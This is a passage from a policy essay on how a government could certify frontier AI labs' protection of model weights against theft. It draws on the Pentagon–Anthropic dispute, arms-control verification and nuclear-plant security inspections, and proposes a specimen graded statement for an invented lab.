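The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The concern has some merit, because a military that relies on a model would be exposed if the supplier could change how the model behaves. Anthropic replied that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority, and that the government was punishing it for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

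The courts reached different results. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), explains that the court considered the designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion.

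The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because they concern different designations under different laws. An official can have a genuine security concern and also want to punish the company, so evidence that supports the concern does not rule out the other motive.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says the Pentagon skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. As Morse (2026) explains in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, the majority had accepted that the Pentagon could act immediately on urgent national security grounds.

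The court had not decided on the request by November 20, so the September ruling stood. Morse expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but they show the court does not always defer to the government on such matters.

The "supply-chain risk" judgment about Anthropic did not concern its defenses against hackers, though the words alone might suggest that. Similarly, President Trump's refusal to certify the Iran deal was not a finding that Iran had cheated.

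Anthropic had a reason to sue the government because the designation cost it business. A lab that the government wrongly called secure would have no such reason, so a court would be less likely to review that judgment.

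## How a certificate of AI lab security could be written

A government that wanted to certify an AI lab's security would have to decide what to assess, who should assess it, and how much of the result to publish. Researchers have applied ideas from arms control to AI, but mostly to how inspectors could gather evidence. The history of compliance reports and certifications is more useful for the next step, in which officials turn secret evidence into a few public sentences.

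### Proposals that borrow from arms control

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how states verified three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than the nuclear verification states had already managed. The preparation would include finding ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets and building an initial, incomplete inspection system that states could extend quickly once they had the political will.

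Later papers work out parts of such a system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers the hard case in which a government gets chip makers, cloud companies and users to work together to deceive the inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects low-tech methods to be critical if countries need verification soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that copies the ABM Treaty's promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and remote sensors.

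*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the idea most relevant to secret annexes, a way for outsiders to check a conclusion without seeing the evidence. Special hardware in a data center could confirm that a company had trained a model within agreed limits, without revealing the technical details or the exact test results. This works for things that hardware can record, such as how much of a certain kind of training took place, but not for things like whether an employee would accept a bribe.

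Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, come closest to a plan for certifying labs. They propose that private auditors examine a company's safety and security, including its defenses against theft, and they grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and mostly believes what the company reports. At the highest, which they based on arms control and considered infeasible in January 2026, the auditor could offer "treaty-grade" confirmation even if the company was trying to cheat. In their sample conclusion for the lowest level, the auditor begins by disclosing how short the evaluation was and that it relied on an API, the connection through which outside software uses a model: "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence".

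### Security findings on nuclear plants

The United States already publishes security findings about private sites without revealing their weaknesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes how this works for nuclear plants. The Commission defines a "design-basis threat", a set of attackers with particular equipment and tactics that every plant must be able to defend against. Once every three years, inspectors, with help from active-duty special forces, design attacks on a plant's likely weak points. A mock adversary force then carries out the attacks against the plant's guards, using simulated weapons.

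In 2025 the Commission ran 33 of these exercises and judged 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. It also has an "indeterminate" category for exercises that go too badly wrong to show a result, but did not use it that year. Congress receives the report in classified and unclassified form. The public can see whether a plant has a finding more serious than "green", the least serious of four grades, but the Commission withholds the details of serious findings because they would help attackers.

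The grades can be too reassuring. Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led only to a green finding, which by definition has "very low" significance. A reader who saw only the colors would not know that some guards had failed to show that their defense plan worked. The published exercise results do include these failures, which is a good reason to print test results beside any grade.

Changes in the number of findings can also mislead. The Commission made 48 percent fewer findings in 2025 than in 2024, partly because it changed its approach to inspections and a lapse in government funding interrupted them. After 2028, it plans to watch one exercise run by the plant's operator instead of running its own. If the number of findings falls again, readers will not know whether the plants have improved or the inspections have become easier to pass.

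### What officials would certify

The argument over Pakistan's bomb was about the meaning of "possess", which Congress had left undefined. The word "stolen" could cause the same problem. A lab might say its weights had not been stolen because an intruder had copied only part of them, had taken a compressed version, or was running the model remotely without copying anything. Lawmakers could prevent this by defining security to mean that nobody can run the model, or a close copy of it, without the lab's permission. They would also have to decide whether the definition covers a rival that trains an imitation on the model's public answers, since protecting the weights cannot prevent that.

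No lab could meet such a broad definition against every conceivable attacker. Officials would have to fail every lab or interpret the definition generously, as they did with the conditions on El Salvador. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this problem by specifying the type of attacker in advance, and a law on AI labs could do the same. Readers would then learn nothing about a lab's security against stronger attackers unless officials had to report on several levels of attacker.

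Officials should also separate factual findings from policy decisions. When President Trump refused to certify the Iran deal on policy grounds, many people thought Iran had failed an inspection. For an AI lab, assessors could report only whether the defenses met the standard, while a named official decided separately whether the government should buy from the lab. Defining "secure enough" is still a policy judgment, because it depends on how much risk the country will accept, but officials can make that judgment once, when they write the standard and don't yet know which labs will pass.

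It helps if different people write the standard and apply it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models cross it. It suggests using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors and leaving the final decision to the agencies. These centers take no money from AI developers, but many depend on the Defense Department, which would be awkward for a lab in a dispute with the Pentagon.

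Assessors need more than two possible findings. The State Department, for example, neither accuses nor clears Burma in its entry on the country. For AI labs, four findings would probably be enough: requirement met, concern, requirement not met, and not determined. "Concern" would mean that assessors had specific evidence of a weakness but had not shown that an attacker could use it to reach the weights.

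Officials might use "not determined" to avoid saying no, so they should have to state what evidence was missing and why. Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do. A lab should not be penalized if the government caused the gap in evidence. The 2025 funding lapse, for example, helped delay the inspection of one nuclear plant until the following year.

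### Passing on disagreement and secret evidence

The heads of the nuclear weapons laboratories write letters on the condition of American warheads, and Cabinet secretaries must pass them on "without change". Assessors' reports on AI labs could have the same protection. The U.S. Code also requires the laboratory heads to identify any underground nuclear tests that are not necessary but "might have value". A similar rule would be useful for AI labs, with assessors having to list the break-in tests they would have liked to run. If the same test appeared on the list every year, Congress would know where the evidence was weakest.

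An honest letter about a lab's defenses would be worth stealing, and each copy sent to a committee would create another chance for it to be leaked or stolen. To reduce that risk, the letter could contain the conclusions, reasons and disagreements, while the technical list of weaknesses stayed at the lab, where cleared congressional staff could read it. This would slow oversight, and the staff might rarely visit.

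The State Department reported "no new adherence issues" on nuclear testing but limited that statement to its unclassified text, so a certificate also needs a rule for its public version. The simplest is to require the public and secret versions to carry the same grades. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary and the auditor attest that it is fair. The attestation would be more useful if the auditor also had to confirm that nothing in the secret part would change a grade.

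The hardest case for this rule is a theft that the government knows about but the thief thinks is still secret. If an intelligence agency is watching the stolen copy, the thief could infer from a sudden "not met" that someone has noticed. Officials could ask for an exception that lets them leave the old grade in place, but readers could then never rely on any grade. It would do less damage to let the government suspend a statement for up to 60 days without giving a reason, provided it had to use the same wording for routine delays. A clever thief might still guess, and some operations would need longer than 60 days.

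### Expiry, penalties and track record

Congress asked for most certifications once a year or every few months, but an AI lab can change much faster. If a lab makes changes that matter for security at random times, about once every two months on average, the chance that it makes none during a six-month certificate is *e*⁻³, or about 5 percent, so an expiry date is not enough. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate list the assumptions it rests on and lapse, or drop to a lower grade, when one of them fails.

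A lab might put off a useful repair if the repair would void its certificate. To prevent this, the rule could let labs make urgent repairs at once and have assessors review them afterward. If a lab moves the model weights to a new site or gives a new contractor access to them, assessors should review the change before the old finding carries over.

If a "no" automatically triggers a harsh penalty, a "yes" is less informative, as the Pakistan certifications showed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead matches its response to the seriousness of the finding. A plant with a green finding only has to correct the fault, while one with worse findings faces extra inspections and, in the extreme case, an order to shut down. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a similar proposal in Congress for AI, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 called the Great American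 AI Act. Under the draft, licensed private verifiers would monitor the most advanced models. A verifier that found a serious failure would leave the penalty to others by notifying the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could then go to court.

Labs may spend too little on security if a bad finding carries no automatic penalty. A compromise is to penalize a lab only if it misses the deadline to repair a weakness. The pressure to be lenient would then move to the second inspection, when an official might be tempted to accept a poor repair. But that inspection would at least cover a specific fault, which is easier to check than the security of an entire lab.

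Finally, officials should publish how their old findings turned out. The Reagan administration was more certain about yellow rain than about the Krasnoyarsk radar, and nobody in government had to compare how the two findings turned out. An AI security office could publish every finding older than five years with a note on any theft discovered since.

The resulting record would be small. Six labs with two findings each per year would produce 60 findings in five years. If 5 percent of those were wrong and half the errors became public, one or two mistakes would be known, too few to tell whether the office was careful or lucky. The review would still be worth doing because it could explain how each known mistake happened.

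### A specimen statement

The following statement is about an invented lab, Quillmere AI, and its invented model, Q4. The strongest attacker in the statement is the one Thiergart and colleagues assume in their draft standard.

| Item | Public statement of March 1, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every copy of the weights of Q4, at the company's own sites and in rented data centers. The statement does not cover research secrets or the model's behavior. |
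| Question | Could the attackers below run Q4, or a close copy, without the company's permission? |
| Tests done | Over four months, three teams made 12 attempts to steal the weights. Two got past the outer defenses. None reached the weights. Inspectors visited every site, including one without notice. |
| Tests not done | The teams did not offer bribes to employees or tamper with chips before delivery. |
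| Criminal groups, and employees acting alone or for them | Requirement met. |
| A state service with 100 specialists and one year | Concern. The company has until June 1 to repair a weakness. |
| A state service with 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion | Not determined. The teams have no test that imitates such an attacker. |
| Dissent | One of the three team leaders would have graded the second attacker "requirement not met". |
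| Secret annex | All three leaders attest that the annex contains the same grades and the same dissent. |
| Expiry | September 1, 2027, or earlier if the company moves the weights to a new site, refuses access to inspectors, or suffers a break-in. |

The statement gives the number of attempts because 12 failed attempts are weaker evidence of security than they seem. If each attempt had an independent 22 percent chance of success, all 12 would still fail about 5 percent of the time. The tests are therefore just about compatible with a lab that would lose its weights in one out of five serious attempts. A real intelligence service might also be better than the teams that tested the lab.

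### Testing the specimen

#### A signer who wants a "yes"

Suppose the military already uses Q4 and the official in charge wants to reassure everyone. He cannot rewrite the team leaders' letters or drop the dissent. But if he can choose which attackers the statement covers, he can leave out the service with 100 specialists. The statement would then list one requirement as met and one as not determined, with no concern or dissent, and every sentence left in it would be true. The law would therefore have to specify the same three attackers for every lab. It would also have to specify the scope, so that he could not exclude the rented data centers.

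The signer could also choose lenient team leaders. Brundage and colleagues worry about companies shopping for a favorable auditor, and a government could do the same. They recommend an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. It would inspect the auditors' work and could take away their credentials. If it also assigned the teams, the signer would have less influence over the result, though he might still have a say in who ran it.

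#### A signer who wants a "no"

The official might instead be in a dispute with Quillmere, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic. He could announce that the government "cannot confirm" that Q4 is safe from the most capable foreign services. This would be true but misleading, because it would be equally true of every other lab with the same grade. Publishing the statements on all labs together, in the same format, would make this easier to spot.

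He could also exploit the expiry terms by treating a trivial intrusion into an office computer as a "break-in" and cancelling the statement. The specimen should therefore let the team leaders decide whether an event matters. The lab also needs a chance to correct factual errors before publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, along with a record of the company's objections and how the auditors dealt with them.

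#### A theft discovered later

Suppose police find Q4 on a criminal group's server in July 2027, and that an employee had sold it in January. The first grade, "requirement met", was then false when the government published it. A careful reader would have seen the risk from the line about tests not done, because nobody had tested bribery, an obvious method for a criminal group. But most readers would have looked only at the grade.

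The specimen should not have included that grade, because assessors should not grade a requirement as met if they skipped one of the attacker's main methods. They could either offer employees fake bribes, which would be unpleasant but possible, or write "not determined". With this correction, the statement would contain one concern, two grades of "not determined" and no requirement clearly met. That may be a fair picture of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that no company then met the third of RAND's five security levels, which covers protection against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. The labs may have improved since.

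A theft by a foreign state would be harder to score. Investigators might never learn whether the thieves had 100 specialists or 400, so the office could always claim that the thieves were stronger than the attacker it had assessed. An outside panel should decide whether they were, and it would sometimes have to say that it could not tell.

### Where the comparison with arms control fails

Inspectors could enter an AI lab, read its records and question its staff, which Pakistan never allowed at Kahuta. This advantage shrinks if the lab chooses what to show them. Brundage and colleagues note that even at the second of their four levels, auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

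Even with better access, inspectors would have trouble measuring security. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no equivalent can detect harmful outcomes from AI systems in advance. Protection against theft is somewhat easier to assess than a model's behavior, since inspectors can count guards, copies of the model and network connections. But they still have to estimate what a foreign intelligence service could do, without being able to test the lab's defenses against that service.

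A lab's relationship with the government is also less predictable than an adversary's. Anyone who read a certification about Pakistan in 1987 knew that the White House wanted to sign it. But as Anthropic's case shows, the government can be an AI lab's customer, its regulator and its opponent in court within two years. A reader may therefore not know whether officials are under pressure to certify the lab or to refuse, so the statement should disclose the government's contracts and lawsuits with the lab.

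A second government could help, as Dutch intelligence did when it confirmed the Russian missile. The obvious candidate is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models from American labs. But *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tests them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders do not know whether the administration's unpublished framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

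Arms control compliance is usually judged against a text that both sides have agreed to. Critics could compare the Krasnoyarsk radar with the words of the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union could argue about what those words meant. No treaty defines a "secure" AI lab, so a government would write the definition and could later change it. Publishing the standard and applying changes only to future assessments would limit abuse of that power.

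A public "no" is also more dangerous for a lab than for a foreign state, because a thief can use the news that a lab is badly defended, while nobody can exploit the news that Russia has broken a treaty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can hide a plant's failed exercise in a national total, but that would hardly work with about six leading labs. Officials could give a lab a few months to repair a weakness before publishing the finding, but customers would meanwhile go on trusting a lab that the government knew to be weak, and the best foreign hackers might already have found the problem. The specimen publishes the concern before the repair, which is risky, though it does not reveal where the weakness is.

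### The case against certifying

Given how presidents have used certifications, a government might do better not to certify labs at all. A signature cannot convey doubt, and many readers would take it as a promise that nobody will steal the weights. A certificate can also become valuable to the developer that holds it. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have had courts presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care unless the person suing them proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". A developer with that much to gain would press hard for a "yes", just as governments pressed to keep American aid. The official summary of the version enacted in September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), no longer mentions the presumption.

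A graded report could convey most of what the Quillmere statement does without anyone having to sign that the lab is secure. But officials can ignore a graded report. When the United States stayed in the INF Treaty for years after finding Russia in violation, no official had to sign a statement defending that choice. Some decisions also have only two answers, such as whether a military agency puts secret data on a lab's systems. The official who makes that decision should have to state in writing that the lab's security is good enough.

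Private assessors' judgment could replace the government's instead of just informing it. Fathom, which promotes this approach, wants the government to set the required outcomes and licensed organizations to check them. Companies would volunteer in exchange for a trusted signal and more legal certainty. California has taken a step in this direction with Senate Bill 813, which gives a state agency until 2028 to begin choosing "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law requires a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting certain audits after that. OpenAI supported both laws. A software industry association opposed them because it feared California's rules would conflict with national and international standards still under development.

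The California audits will probably reveal little about whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model. They cover the controls a company needs to comply with state law, which sets no minimum level of security for model weights. An auditor could therefore accurately confirm that a lab was keeping its security commitments even if those commitments were modest.

Private assessors have no stake in the government's disputes with a lab, and they can publish what officials might prefer to hide. But they may depend on the lab for money. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may expect future work to depend on a favorable result, even if the fee does not, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 toward other ways of paying auditors. Private assessors may also know too little about the attackers, because the best information on what Chinese or Russian hackers can do is classified.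 An assessor without clearance could only guess how a lab would fare against them.

The cheapest alternative is for companies to certify themselves. Anthropic has proposed a law that would require companies to publish their safety frameworks and certify that they comply with them. Regulators could then hold a company to a specific statement, but no outsider would have checked it.

The best arrangement is probably to have outside assessors, some with security clearances, write graded reports on every leading lab, and to ask officials for a certification only when a particular decision depends on it. The largest AI companies could easily afford this, since Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that even their most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year. With these reports in place, the certification could be narrow. Before an agency put secret data on a lab's systems,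 for example, an official might certify that the lab had repaired every weakness in the latest report and that the assessors had tested the repairs. Anyone with access to the report could later check whether the certification was true.
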